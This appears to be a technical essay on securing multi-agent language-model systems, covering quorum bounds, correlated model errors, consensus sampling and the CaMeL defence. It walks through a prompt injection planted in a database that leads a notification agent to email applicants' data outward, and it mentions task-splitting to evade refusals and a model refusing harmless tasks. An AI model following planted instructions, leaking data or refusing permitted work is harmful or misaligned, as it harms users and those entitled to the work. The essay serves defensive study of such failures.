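Suppose the company runs the counting code on two computers, each with its own copy of the database, so that it can keep counting if one is lost. Customer 4417 sends two letters, one asking for deliveries at 8 Quay Street and the other at 3 Mill Lane. Both requests are genuine, but the two computers must apply them in the same order. An honest validator, meaning one that follows the voting rules, approves only one proposal as the next change to a record.

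A quorum of four is too small. Validators 1, 2 and 3 might approve Quay Street as the next change while 4, 5 and 6 approve Mill Lane. If validator 7, which is Byzantine, tells the first computer that it approves Quay Street and the second that it approves Mill Lane, each computer counts four approvals and the databases end up with different addresses.

Two quorums of size q, drawn from N validators, share at least 2q − N members. If at most f validators are Byzantine, a shared group larger than f must include an honest validator, which won't have approved both proposals. So the first requirement is

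2q − N > f.

Byzantine validators may also refuse to vote, so the honest ones must be able to reach the quorum without them:

q ≤ N − f.

The first condition requires 2q > N + f, and the second requires 2q ≤ 2N − 2f. Both can hold only if N > 3f, so the smallest system that satisfies both has N = 3f + 1 validators and a quorum of 2f + 1. The company's arrangement of seven validators and a quorum of five is the case f = 2.

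Lamport and colleagues found that unforgeable signatures remove the limit if every message arrives within a known time. If messages can be late, a validator that refuses to vote looks the same as a slow one, and the limit applies again.

### Agreeing on a wrong address

This calculation doesn't take into account what the letter says. *The Honest Quorum Problem*, also by He and Yu, describes a case in which no validator is Byzantine, but five misjudge the same proposal and approve it. Every signature is valid, no validator votes twice, and both computers apply the same change, so all the voting protocol's guarantees hold even though the change is wrong.

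Counting the votes differently would not help, because five approvals of 18 Quay Street look the same whether the letter says 8 or 18, and any rule based only on the votes must give the same result in both cases. The paper proves that a system also needs a fixed test of whether a change is correct, a verifier it can trust, independent evidence, or a limit on how many honest validators can be wrong together. For handwritten letters the company has no fixed test and no verifier it can simply trust, so it depends mostly on the last two.

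### Adding honest mistakes to the bound

He and Yu add two numbers to f. The first, e, is the number of honest validators that may approve the same bad proposal. The second, u, is the number whose votes may be unusable when a proposal is good, because they reject it, abstain or answer too late. The evaluator chooses an acceptable probability of exceeding each number. If that probability is 1 percent, e is the smallest number for which more than e mistaken approvals occur at most 1 percent of the time.

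A bad proposal can collect f votes from Byzantine validators and e from honest ones, so blocking it requires

q > f + e.

Preventing two conflicting changes requires the same overlap as before:

q > (N + f)/2.

The number e doesn't appear here because a mistaken validator still approves only one proposal. Finally, a good proposal has to pass even if the Byzantine validators withhold their votes and u honest votes are unusable:

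q ≤ N − f − u.

With e and u both zero, these conditions reduce to the classical limit.

For the company, we can take N = 7, f = 1 and u = 1. Setting u = 1 is reasonable if each of the six honest validators independently rejects 2 percent of good proposals, because there is then a 99.4 percent chance that at most one of them rejects a given good proposal.

| Honest validators that wrongly approve (e) | Quorum needed to block a bad change | Quorum needed to prevent conflicting changes | Largest quorum that passes a good change | Quorums that work |
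|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 | None |

A quorum of five is the only one that works when e is 3 or less. No quorum works when e is 4, the size of family A. In that case, all four family A validators make the same mistake, and the Byzantine validator, which must be in family B, supplies the fifth approval.

This case is routine when the reader is adversarial, because the family A validators normally approve its false outputs. The reader's threat model avoids the problem only by assuming that no family B validator is adversarial.

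An eighth validator would help if it came from a third family and could see the letter. Then N is 8, e is still 4, and a quorum of six meets all three conditions. An eighth validator from family A would raise e to 5. The quorum would then have to be seven to block a bad change, but only six votes could be counted on for a good change. Each further validator from family A raises both numbers by one, so the quorum would always be one vote too high. The company could also keep seven validators and replace one from family A with one from the third family, which would lower e to 3.

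These thresholds require far fewer validators than treating every mistaken validator as Byzantine. With f = 1 and e = 3, that approach would require 3 × 4 + 1 = 13 validators instead of seven.

The difficulty is knowing e. To estimate it, the company can prepare bad proposals for letters whose correct change it already knows, then count how many honest validators approve each one. If none of 300 independent proposals receives more than three mistaken approvals, the 95 percent upper bound on the chance that a proposal receives more than three is 1 percent. The claim about the reader is stricter, since it allows a family B validator to be fooled on only about 1 attempt in 1,000. Supporting that claim would take about 3,000 trials without a failure.

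Those proposals should come from the red team. *The Honest Quorum Problem* warns that a value of e measured on ordinary work may not hold when an adversary chooses the cases. The measurement also goes out of date, so the paper suggests repeating it about every 30 days and whenever a model, tool or document source changes. A company that rents its models may find it harder to learn that a model has changed than to repeat the measurement.

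### Why more copies cannot remove a shared failure

Suppose seven copies of one model vote, with a quorum of five. On 2 percent of bad proposals, a shared flaw makes every copy approve. On the other bad proposals, each copy has a 5 percent chance of approving, independently of the others. Each copy therefore approves about 6.9 percent of bad proposals.

An evaluator who measured the 6.9 percent and assumed independence would expect five or more mistaken approvals on about 1 bad proposal in 34,000. The true rate is about 1 in 50. With 70 copies and a quorum of 50, the rate would still be about 1 in 50, because extra copies protect only against independent mistakes. He and Yu prove more generally that if a shared flaw makes enough validators approve to fill a quorum, the chance of a bad change is at least the chance of that flaw taking effect.

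To find such a flaw, the company has to count how many validators approve each bad proposal, because measuring how often pairs fail together isn't enough. Imagine three validators and four equally common kinds of bad proposal. In one system, all three validators approve the first kind, and a different single validator approves each of the other kinds. In a second system, a different pair approves each of the first three kinds, and no validator approves the fourth. In both systems, each validator approves half of the bad proposals, and any two validators both approve a quarter of them. But all three approve a quarter of the bad proposals in the first system and none in the second.

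### How often separate versions fail together

Engineers once hoped to avoid shared failures by having separate teams write the same program. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, and the researchers ran every version on a million test inputs.

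Six of the programs never failed, and most of the others failed on fewer than one input in 1,000. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on a few of those, even though the programmers had never spoken to one another. This was far more often than if the programs had failed independently, and Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence with 99 percent confidence.

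Language models often make the same mistakes, which makes voting among them less reliable. Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). In one set of leaderboard results, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would match only a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers, so using better models may not make voting safer.

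*The Honest Quorum Problem* cites similar findings. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that polling models can do no better than taking a single answer, and can amplify a misconception the models share. In a study of code generation, mixing models improved robustness, but the models' errors still clustered.

A yes-or-no vote is especially vulnerable to shared errors. Two readers might misread a house number in different ways, and comparing their outputs would reveal the problem. But two validators that wrongly approve the same proposal give the same answer, so both errors count as votes for it.

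### Agents that seem to beat the limit

In some experiments, groups of language-model agents appear to tolerate far more adversaries than the classical limit allows. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, connected seven agents in various patterns, made up to six of them malicious, and let them exchange answers over several rounds. With six malicious agents, the group still reached the right answer on 70 to 90 percent of arithmetic word problems, depending on the pattern of connections. When the task was to judge whether requests were safe, the range was 10 to 90 percent.

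Many of the malicious agents, however, gave correct answers. Each task had ten questions, so the seven agents gave 70 first answers. In arithmetic, when every agent could talk to every other, 44 of those first answers were right. The one honest agent gave at most ten of these, so the six malicious agents got at least 34 of their 60 right. By the end, they had at least 47 right. They were weak adversaries, since they started out mostly correct and then improved.

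Zheng and colleagues then built a method that gives more weight to confident agents. In one version, each agent reports its confidence. Another estimates confidence from the model's internal activity, using a small classifier trained to predict whether an answer is correct. In tests of the second version, all six malicious agents began with wrong answers, but the group reached the right answer every time on both tasks.

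This result is more impressive, but it depends on the adversary's cooperation. The method tells each agent to adopt a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident. In the fully connected group, all six malicious agents did so and finished with the right answer. A real adversary could ignore the instruction, and an evaluator could not trust a confidence reading that the adversary supplied. The researchers also tested only ten questions, which they chose because strong models did much better on them than weak ones. Even if the questions had been a random sample, ten successes out of ten would be consistent with a true success rate of 74 percent.

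Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested adversaries that lie about their confidence. In their own method, each agent scores its neighbours' answers itself. It discards up to F of the lowest-scoring answers, but only if they score below its own, then revises its answer using the rest.

This works only if discarding messages does not cut the group into isolated parts. Lee and colleagues therefore require the communication graph to be "r-robust", with r equal to F + 1. In an r-robust graph, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside its own group. If seven agents are all connected to each other, the smaller of any two groups has at most three members, so each member has at least four neighbours outside it. Thus r is 4 and F is 3, whereas the classical limit for seven participants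 is two.

In one experiment, four honest agents running GPT-5.6 Sol faced three adversaries on problems from a mathematics competition. The adversaries gave a weaker model's answers and claimed complete confidence.

| Method | Problems on which most honest agents were right at the end |
|---|---|
| Weighting answers by reported confidence, as in Zheng and colleagues | 10.0% |
| Each agent scoring its neighbours, as in Lee and colleagues | 93.3% |

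The first row shows how badly a voting scheme can fail when it trusts what an adversary reports about itself. The second result is less impressive than it looks. Before the agents exchanged any messages, the four honest ones had answered every problem correctly and the three adversaries had answered every one wrongly, so a simple majority vote on the first answers would have been right every time. Talking to the adversaries lowered the honest agents' accuracy by almost 7 percentage points.

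Discussion can help when the honest agents are weaker. Lee and colleagues tested a group of agents on 500 mathematics problems, with four running a small open model, two running a smaller one, and one acting as an adversary. Under their method, the accuracy of the weakest honest agents rose from about 43 percent to between 55 and 60 percent, and the stronger ones also improved slightly.

All these tests used groups of seven or nine agents and one kind of adversary, which replayed a weaker model's answers and did not write arguments designed to win high scores from the other agents. Given the results of adaptive attacks on other defences, there is little reason to assume that the method would withstand an adaptive attack.

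### Why checkable answers make a difference

The one-third limit comes from a setting where participants can't check what they hear. If one general says that the commander ordered a retreat and another says that he ordered an attack, a loyal general can't independently find out which order was given. The answer to an arithmetic problem, however, doesn't depend on what anyone reports, so an agent that can do the arithmetic can reject six wrong answers as easily as one.

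These experiments don't refute the classical result, because they measure whether agents find a correct answer, while the theorem concerns whether participants can agree on something that only some of them know. If ordinary code could check each answer, f + 1 agents would be enough to tolerate f adversaries, provided the honest agent got the answer right. But if a system counts votes without checking the answers, six adversaries that refuse to change theirs will outvote one honest agent even on simple arithmetic.

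The company's problem is somewhere between the two. The family B validators can check a proposal against the letter, but the check depends on a model's judgement and may fail in the same way for all three. The family A validators can't make that check. Giving a validator the letter therefore helps more than increasing its voting weight.

### Choosing among written answers

When agents write answers instead of voting yes or no, the system needs a way to choose among them. Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, point out that agents voting on one leader's answer can accept a poor one when better ones are available. In their system, DecentLLMs, one group of agents writes answers and another group scores them. The system combines the scores using the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them, so that a minority of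 dishonest scorers can't move the result very far.

Wang and colleagues attacked DecentLLMs and several other systems. Agents worked in groups of ten on 500 tasks in education, finance, healthcare, law and news. In one group per task, two of the ten agents were malicious. Two adversaries among ten agents is well within the classical limit, yet attacks on existing methods succeeded up to 100 percent of the time. Against DecentLLMs, the best-informed attacker caused a wrong final answer in 90 to 94 percent of tasks. Four older attacks did so in at most 15 percent of tasks under the same conditions.

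The geometric median protects DecentLLMs only against malicious scorers, whose number is f in He and Yu's terms. In this test the scorers were honest, but the malicious agents wrote answers that persuaded them. The attack therefore raised e, the number of honest participants that make the same mistake.

Wang and colleagues' alternative, SecMAS, compares the answers with one another instead of asking a model which is best. It converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measures how similar the answers are. With ten agents, two of them malicious, each answer's score is the sum of its similarities to the six closest others, and SecMAS picks the answer with the highest score.

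Comparing each answer with only the six closest to it limits how much two malicious answers can damage an honest answer's score. Each answer has nine others to compare with, so three are left out, and at least one of those three must be honest. The six closest are at least as similar to the answer being scored as that honest one is. Attacks designed specifically against SecMAS almost never succeeded.

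Wang and colleagues also prove a loose guarantee. If every honest answer has a similarity of at least 0.95 to the truth, where 1 means identical in direction, the formula for ten agents guarantees only that the chosen answer's similarity is above about 0.49. The experimental results were much better than that, but the proof does not explain why.

SecMAS would probably be a poor way to check addresses. "8 Quay Street" and "18 Quay Street" are nearly the same text, so a measure of overall meaning might barely distinguish them. The method also relies on honest answers clustering around the truth. If the eight honest agents share a misconception, SecMAS will tend to select it.

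The company's count of approvals has one advantage over all of these systems because a malicious validator can't attach an argument to its vote. Any persuasive text has to enter the system earlier, through the reader, the planner or the letter.

### Consensus sampling

The company could also replace its single reader with several and compare the probability each one assigns to an output. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes a way to do this when some of the models may be adversarial. The method takes k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, but it doesn't require knowing which ones.

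In each round, the software picks one of the k models at random and samples an output from it. It then computes the probability that each model assigns to that output. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest values divided by the average of all k. If it rejects the output, it tries again, and after R rejections it abstains.

For example, three readers, two of them safe, read a letter that says 8 Quay Street. Each safe reader gives "8" a probability of 97 percent and "18" a probability of 3 percent, while the adversarial reader always outputs "18". If the software draws "18", the two lowest probabilities average 0.03 and all three average about 0.353, so it accepts "18" only 8.5 percent of the time (0.03/0.353). If it draws "8", the two lowest average 0.485 and all three average about 0.647, so it accepts "8" 75 percent of the time.

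| Rounds allowed (R) | Outputs "8" | Outputs "18" | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.5% | 3.0% | 48.5% |
| 3 | 83.4% | 5.2% | 11.4% |
| 5 | 91.6% | 5.7% | 2.7% |

Picking one of the three readers at random would give "18" about 35 percent of the time. Kalai and colleagues prove that the risk is never more than R times the average risk of the s safest models, whatever the others do. With five rounds, the guaranteed limit in this example is 15 percent, and the actual risk is 5.7 percent. The proof holds for any definition of a bad output, even if nobody can recognise one.

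The method sometimes abstains instead of answering. More rounds make an answer more likely but weaken the guarantee. The abstention rate also depends on how much the safe models' probabilities overlap. With three models, two of them safe, and an overlap of 0.2, the probability of abstaining after R rounds is at most 0.9^R. Getting that bound below 10 percent takes 22 rounds, and the guarantee then limits risk only to 22 times the safe models' average.

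For long text, the overlap may be so small that the method almost always abstains, because two good models rarely give similar probabilities to the same thousand words. The method works better for short outputs, since overlap on a yes-or-no decision is the same as ordinary agreement, and overlap on a house number is nearly as simple.

Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on images, using 30 prompts and three sources, one of which secretly encoded a fictitious credit card number in its pictures. Choosing a source at random would give a picture with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned such a picture. It abstained on 37 percent of prompts when R was 1 and on none when R was 4. Kalai and colleagues present the experiment as a sanity check. The adversarial source was easy to catch because it gave its own picture a probability of 1 and every other picture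 0. With only 30 prompts, the 95 percent interval for the rate of unsafe pictures extends to 12 percent.

Their bound on leaks is more informative. An adversary can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits per response, or two bits when R is 3. Leaking the 67-bit encoding of the card number would therefore take at least 34 responses. That is slow, but a system that answers thousands of requests could still leak the number.

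To use consensus sampling, the company would have to give the letters to three models instead of one and get each model's probability for outputs it didn't write, which providers of rented models may not allow. The guarantee is also only relative to the safe models, so if both safe readers mistake a smudged 8 for 18, consensus sampling will still output 18.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) objects that frequent abstention makes the method less useful, and that colluding models can weaken it by giving safe outputs very low probabilities. The paper's alternative never abstains. After R rejections, it shortlists the rejected outputs that came closest to acceptance. For each one, it adds up the k − s highest probabilities that the models gave it, then returns the output with the largest total.

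With three readers, two of them safe, that total is just the highest probability. The adversarial reader gives "18" a probability of 1, while the safe readers give "8" only 0.97, so "18" wins whenever both are on the shortlist. The paper's risk bound includes an extra term for this final step, which is small only if the method rarely reaches it. When the models disagree a lot, the method will reach it often, and the company would do better to let the system abstain and have a clerk read the letter.

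## When results for parts hold for the whole system

By now the company could have separate test results for the reader, the planner, the validators and the counting code. It would like to combine these results into one claim about the system and to keep relying on them after it replaces a model. Both steps need an argument beyond the test scores.

### Safe apart, unsafe together

In the revised system, the three family B validators see the letter. If only the reader is adversarial, it still has to fool one of those three. If only validator 5, from family B, is adversarial, the reader and planner still produce correct proposals, and one dishonest vote can't replace them. Both tests could find no failures. But if the reader and validator 5 are adversarial together, family A's four votes and validator 5's make five, so every false address goes through.

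If a system is safe when an adversary controls two components, it is also safe when the adversary controls only one of them, because an adversary who controls both could always have one behave normally. Testing the largest sets of components that the adversary might control therefore also covers the smaller sets within them.

Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove that no certificate for single agents can determine which pairs are safe. For example, suppose there are two senders and two receivers, numbered 1 and 2. Each sender sends its own number and stops. Each receiver runs a dangerous program if it gets its own number and otherwise stops. All four agents are harmless alone. Sender 1 is safe with receiver 2, and sender 2 is safe with receiver 1, so a certificate that accepts every safe pair must accept all four agents. It therefore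 accepts sender 1 and receiver 1, which are unsafe together.

The proof does not rule out a stricter certificate that accepts only agents that stay safe whatever messages they receive. This certificate would reject both receivers, excluding the two safe pairs along with the two unsafe ones, but that tradeoff is often worthwhile.

Real models show the same effect. Franco and Gershenson cite an experiment by Jones and colleagues in which a combination of models produced vulnerable code in 43 percent of trials, compared with 3 percent for the models alone. In another, by Kothamasu and colleagues, models refused 88 to 96 percent of harmful tasks when they saw the whole task, but only 6 to 17 percent when the task was split into harmless-looking pieces.

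An evaluator could check the whole system as one big agent, but it may have too many states to check. If each agent can be in N states, n agents can be in up to Nⁿ combinations of states, so nine agents with 1,000 states each can have up to 10²⁷ combinations.

### Assume-guarantee reasoning

Computer scientists can avoid that search by writing down what each part needs from the others (its assumption) and what it provides in return (its guarantee). *Proofs of Networks of Processes* (Misra and Chandy, 1981) specifies each process by such a pair of assertions. *A Proof Technique for Rely/Guarantee Properties* (Stark, 1986) restates this clearly, using r for the assumption and s for the guarantee. The guarantee s must hold before any message has passed. After that, if r has held at every point before the latest message, s must hold up to and including that message.

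To combine the parts, let R be all their assumptions together and S all their guarantees together. Let R₀ be what the whole system assumes about the outside world, and S₀ what it should guarantee. Two checks are enough:

S implies S₀, and

R₀ and S together imply R.

The first check confirms that the parts provide what the system is meant to guarantee. The second confirms that the outside world or the other parts meet each part's requirements.

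Suppose the company wants to guarantee that every change in the database has five genuine approvals. The counting code guarantees that it makes no change without five votes, assuming that each vote carries its true sender's name and that no other program can write to the database. The message software guarantees that the names are correct, and the company guarantees that only the counting code holds the write credential. These two guarantees satisfy the code's assumptions, and neither depends on how a model behaves, so the result holds even if all nine models are adversarial.

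To treat a component as adversarial, the evaluator deletes its guarantee from S, keeps only the limits that other software enforces on it, and runs the two checks again. If another part relied on the deleted guarantee, the second check fails and identifies the dependency.

*Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) shows how easy it is to miss an assumption. Two processes find the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeatedly subtracting the smaller from the larger. A programmer then splits one process's step in two, so that it first copies the other number and later subtracts the copy. The new version is correct only if the other number doesn't change between the two steps. This holds because the other process changes its number only when that number is the larger one. The same code could give a wrong answer if someone reused it with a process that doesn't follow this rule.

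Combining guarantees takes more care when each component's guarantee depends on the other's. In another of their examples, one process repeatedly sets c to the value of d, and the other sets d to the value of c. Both variables start at 0. Each process can guarantee that its own variable will always be 0, assuming the other's is. Together, these guarantees establish that both variables stay at 0, because whichever process changed its variable first would break its guarantee while its assumption still held. Each process can also guarantee that its variable will eventually be 1, assuming the other's will. These guarantees don't establish that either variable will ever be 1. Both variables stay at 0 for ever, and both guarantees still hold because neither assumption is met.

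Parts may rely on one another in a circle to establish an "always" promise, such as "the code never applies an unrequested change", because a process breaks such a promise at a particular moment. No single moment breaks an "eventually" promise, such as "every letter gets an answer", so circular reliance is not enough to establish it. Suppose the code waited for an archive's confirmation before each write, and the archive waited for the write before confirming. Each would finish as soon as the other did, so neither would finish and no customer would ever get a new address. For "eventually" promises, Stark requires at least one link in every circle of reliance to hold unconditionally.

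The timing of a guarantee also matters when a component is adversarial. Abadi and Lamport first wrote specifications in the form "if the assumption holds, so does the guarantee". This let a component break its guarantee and still meet the specification if its environment later broke the assumption. They then changed the form to require that the guarantee hold for at least one step longer than the assumption.

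Before anyone can reuse a part, someone has to state what it assumes about its environment and prove that its guarantee holds in every environment that meets that assumption. A score such as "blocks 97 percent of attacks" comes only from the environments the testers built, and it usually has no written assumption that the maker of the next part could check that part's output against.

Contracts can still be useful for language-model agents if ordinary software enforces them. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) applies them to the sequence of tools an agent calls. One contract assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorisation, and guarantees that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. A program can check this guarantee by comparing each refund with the limit. But if the policy service is adversarial and supplies a false limit, the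 agent can issue excessive refunds without breaking the contract, because the guarantee applies only when the authorisation is valid.

### Universal composability

Cryptographers needed an even stronger standard because their protocols run on networks alongside other protocols that nobody can list in advance. *Universally Composable Security* (Canetti, 2001) presents a framework in which a protocol that meets the framework's definition of security stays secure inside any larger system.

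The definition compares two worlds. In the real world, the participants run the protocol and an attacker interferes. In the ideal world, they hand their inputs to a perfectly trustworthy service, which does the job and returns the results. A program called the environment chooses the inputs, sees the outputs, talks to the attacker throughout and finally guesses which world it is in. The protocol is secure if, for every real attacker, there is an ideal-world attacker that makes the two worlds look alike to every efficient environment Z:

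|P(Z guesses "real" in the real world) − P(Z guesses "real" in the ideal world)| ≤ ε,

where ε is negligibly small. If an attack did real damage that the ideal service would have prevented, some environment could notice the damage and tell the worlds apart.

This makes reuse almost automatic. If a system contains three such protocols, an engineer can replace one with its ideal service. The rest of the system counts as part of an environment, and no environment can distinguish the protocol from the ideal service by more than ε. Replacing the other two in the same way brings the total difference to at most 3ε. The engineer can then analyse the system as if it contained three perfect services.

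Commitments show what can go wrong under a weaker definition. A commitment fixes a value now and reveals it later, like a sealed envelope. In some schemes, Bob can turn Alice's sealed bid into one that is a pound higher without learning what she bid, then open his after she opens hers. He outbids her even though the scheme kept her bid secret, as designed. Canetti and Fischlin, in *Universally Composable Commitments*, define a commitment that behaves like an ideal service when run alongside any other protocols, which prevents this attack.

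They also prove that two parties cannot build such a commitment without extra help, typically a setup they both trust. Prabhakaran and Sahai (2004), in *New Notions of Security*, removed the need for trusted setup by changing how the two worlds are compared. Under a standard this demanding, a task may have no solution until someone relaxes the definition or adds a trusted part.

Tests of the reader fall short of the definition in two ways. First, they use a handful of environments, while the definition covers all of them, including any built around the same reader in the future. Second, the definition requires comparison with a precise ideal service, and nobody can write "returns whatever the letter requests" as a program, though a clerk would understand it. The company could still borrow the idea by asking a red team to distinguish the reader's output from a clerk's transcriptions. If the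 red team can do so, the reader has a flaw; otherwise, the company has some evidence but not a proof.

### When every agent uses CaMeL

CaMeL, a leading defence for language-model agents, shows the gap between secure parts and a secure system. Debenedetti and colleagues designed it in 2025 to stop text from outsiders taking control of an agent. It splits the agent between two models. A planning model sees the user's instruction but not the contents of any email, web page or database entry. It writes a short program that determines which tools the agent may call. A quarantined model reads the outside text, for example to summarise it, but cannot call tools. A custom interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from.

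The result is control-flow integrity, which means only trusted information determines the set of paths the agent's tool calls can take. A hostile email can still influence which existing branch of the program the agent follows, but it can't add a new one.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested whether this property holds when agents give one another work. They built a system of three agents, all running CaMeL on GPT-5.2, in which an orchestrator could call a database agent and a notification agent. The user asked the orchestrator to send a summary of all job applicants to Julie on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

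The first two agents worked as designed. Their planning models never received the database's contents, so their programs were the same with and without the planted instruction. But the orchestrator's program then pasted the summary into its message to the notification agent, which treats any message from the orchestrator as its user's instruction. The notification agent's planning model treated the planted text as part of the task and wrote a program that sent the details to both Julie and the outside address.

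Each agent met its own guarantee, but the guarantee depended on the assumption that whatever arrives as the user's instruction is trustworthy, and that assumption was false. In the terms of Misra and Chandy, the orchestrator's guarantee did not imply the notification agent's assumption, so the second check would have failed before anyone ran an attack. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering". Bad data can also travel through several parts of an ordinary program, as it did in curl, but here it gained authority as it passed between agents.

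### The theorem and the repair

Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that the failure is general. Their theorem covers systems arranged as a tree, in which each agent except the one at the top takes instructions from exactly one parent. If such a system has at least two agents and at least one tool that returns untrusted data, it lacks control-flow integrity, even if every agent has it individually.

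The proof assumes that agents are flexible in two ways. First, for any agent and any of its tools (which can include other agents), some instruction makes the agent call the tool and return the result. Second, some instruction makes the agent call one tool and then another, with the input to the second depending on the output of the first.

If an agent can read untrusted data, outside text can reach a planning model as an instruction. If the agent has a child, some instruction makes it read the data and then send the child a message that depends on the data. If it has no child, it has a parent, and some instruction makes the parent call the agent, receive the data, and call the agent again with a message that depends on the first reply.

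The assumption is mild for general-purpose agents, since an orchestrator mostly passes results along. It would be false if agents could send one another only a few fixed commands. The theorem also shows only that some instruction exposes the system, so a company whose users never give such an instruction would not see the failure.

The repair, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into two channels. One carries a plain-language instruction, which the interpreter rejects if any part of it came from a tool. The other carries named values, which the receiving agent's program can use but its planning model can't read. For example, the orchestrator would write "send the provided summary to Julie" and attach the summary separately. Outside data can no longer enter an instruction, so the proof's crucial step fails.

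Peters-Gill and colleagues then compared three arrangements on MultiAgentDojo, a set of office, banking, Slack and travel tasks that they adapted for several agents. They tested each model against 949 attacks under each arrangement, and measured task completion separately on 97 tasks without attacks.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded: no CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL | Tasks completed: no CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
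|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 67.6% | 44.1% | 35.5% |

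Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the drop in task performance from multi-CaMeL, beyond that from CaMeL on each agent, as generally modest. That is fair for Fable 5, whose low scores come partly from refusing harmless tasks. But the description is hard to accept for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, because switching to multi-CaMeL lost them more than a third of the tasks they could still complete with CaMeL on each agent. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL on each agent lowered scores by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered them by another 3.2. Most failures under both defences occurred because an agent had to settle its plan before seeing the data and couldn't add a step when a result required one.

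### How a 0.2 percent average can hide a reliable attack

The same paper reports an average attack success rate of 0.2 percent, shows an attack getting through, and proves that such openings are general. These findings are all right because the average covers a fixed set of attacks on a fixed set of tasks, while the theorem is about whether any opening exists.

The percentages for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correspond to five and four successful attacks, so the average is based on nine successes in 4,745 runs. All nine were cases of boundary laundering. In one, the user asked for feedback on two people's websites. The orchestrator pasted a web page into its message to the Slack agent, which then sent a malicious link to someone else. Many tasks don't give an attacker this opportunity because they don't require one agent to pass outside text to another as part of an instruction. Those tasks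 lower the average without making the vulnerable tasks safer. For a business that sends out website feedback all day, the rate for that task is more relevant than the average.

The attacks were also not designed around this weakness. GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without CaMeL, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading that as general robustness. In a separate check, applying CaMeL to each agent stopped an attack that depended on hijacking a database agent, but they ran only five trials, and the result is compatible with an attack success rate of up to 45 percent.

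The same caution applies to the repair. With no successes in 949 attacks, the 95 percent interval for each model still reaches 0.4 percent and overlaps the interval for GPT-4.1 with CaMeL on each agent. The argument about the two channels is a better reason to prefer multi-CaMeL, but it depends on the interpreter, which can miss some indirect dependencies. For instance, if a program chooses its next instruction based on an email's contents, the interpreter might still label that instruction as trusted.

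The guarantee also has limits that matter for the example company. It covers only trees of agents in which each call starts afresh. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave shared memory, circular conversations and agents of equal rank to future work. The guarantee also assumes that the planning models are honest, so it would not contain an adversarial planner. It protects the choice of actions more than the accuracy of the data. If the reader outputs 18 Quay Street, multi-CaMeL could pass the wrong number unchanged to the database.

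The company could still use the idea. The planner needs to be told that a customer wants a new delivery address, but it doesn't need to read the address. The code could give it the instruction "replace the delivery address with the attached value" and insert the address afterwards. This wouldn't protect the family B validators, because they have to read both the address and the letter to compare them.

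### Why failure rates do not simply multiply

Suppose the company adds a second safeguard behind the validators, and each one misses 5 percent of attacks when tested alone. It is tempting to multiply and report that only 0.25 percent get past both. The correct formula is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

The last factor equals 5 percent only if the safeguards fail independently. If each safeguard misses 50 of 1,000 test attacks, the joint miss rate can range from 0, when they miss no attacks in common, to 5 percent, when they miss the same 50 and the second safeguard adds nothing. Their separate scores are the same across this range.

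Two safeguards built on related models will probably miss many of the same attacks, since an address that looks plausible to one tends to look plausible to the other. Running the second safeguard on the attacks that got past the first measures this overlap directly, but it requires a large test. If 50 of 1,000 attacks get past the first safeguard and the second stops all 50, the 95 percent upper bound on the second's miss rate for such attacks is still 5.8 percent.

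Even a correct joint rate applies only to the mix of attacks in the test, and an adversary can keep repeating the attacks that succeed.

The arithmetic changes when a system needs every part to work, instead of needing just one safeguard to catch the problem. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose three layers of checks for an agent, covering its plan, the situation it is in and its physical movements. The system is safe only if all three guarantees hold. If they hold with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, then

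P(all hold) ≥ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2,

whatever the dependence between them. With 95 percent for each, the bound is 85 percent. Independence would give 85.7 percent, and failures that always coincided would give 95 percent. So shared failures help here, because they concentrate the trouble in fewer runs, while for a backup safeguard they are the main danger. An evaluator who copies a formula from one arrangement to the other can get the direction of the error wrong.

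Bensalem and colleagues also give the exact version, which multiplies the first layer's success rate by the second layer's success rate given that the first succeeded, and so on. Testers can't calculate these conditional rates from a model's design, so they have to estimate them from runs. But the steps within a run depend on one another, so the usual statistical methods don't apply.

### A main component and its checker

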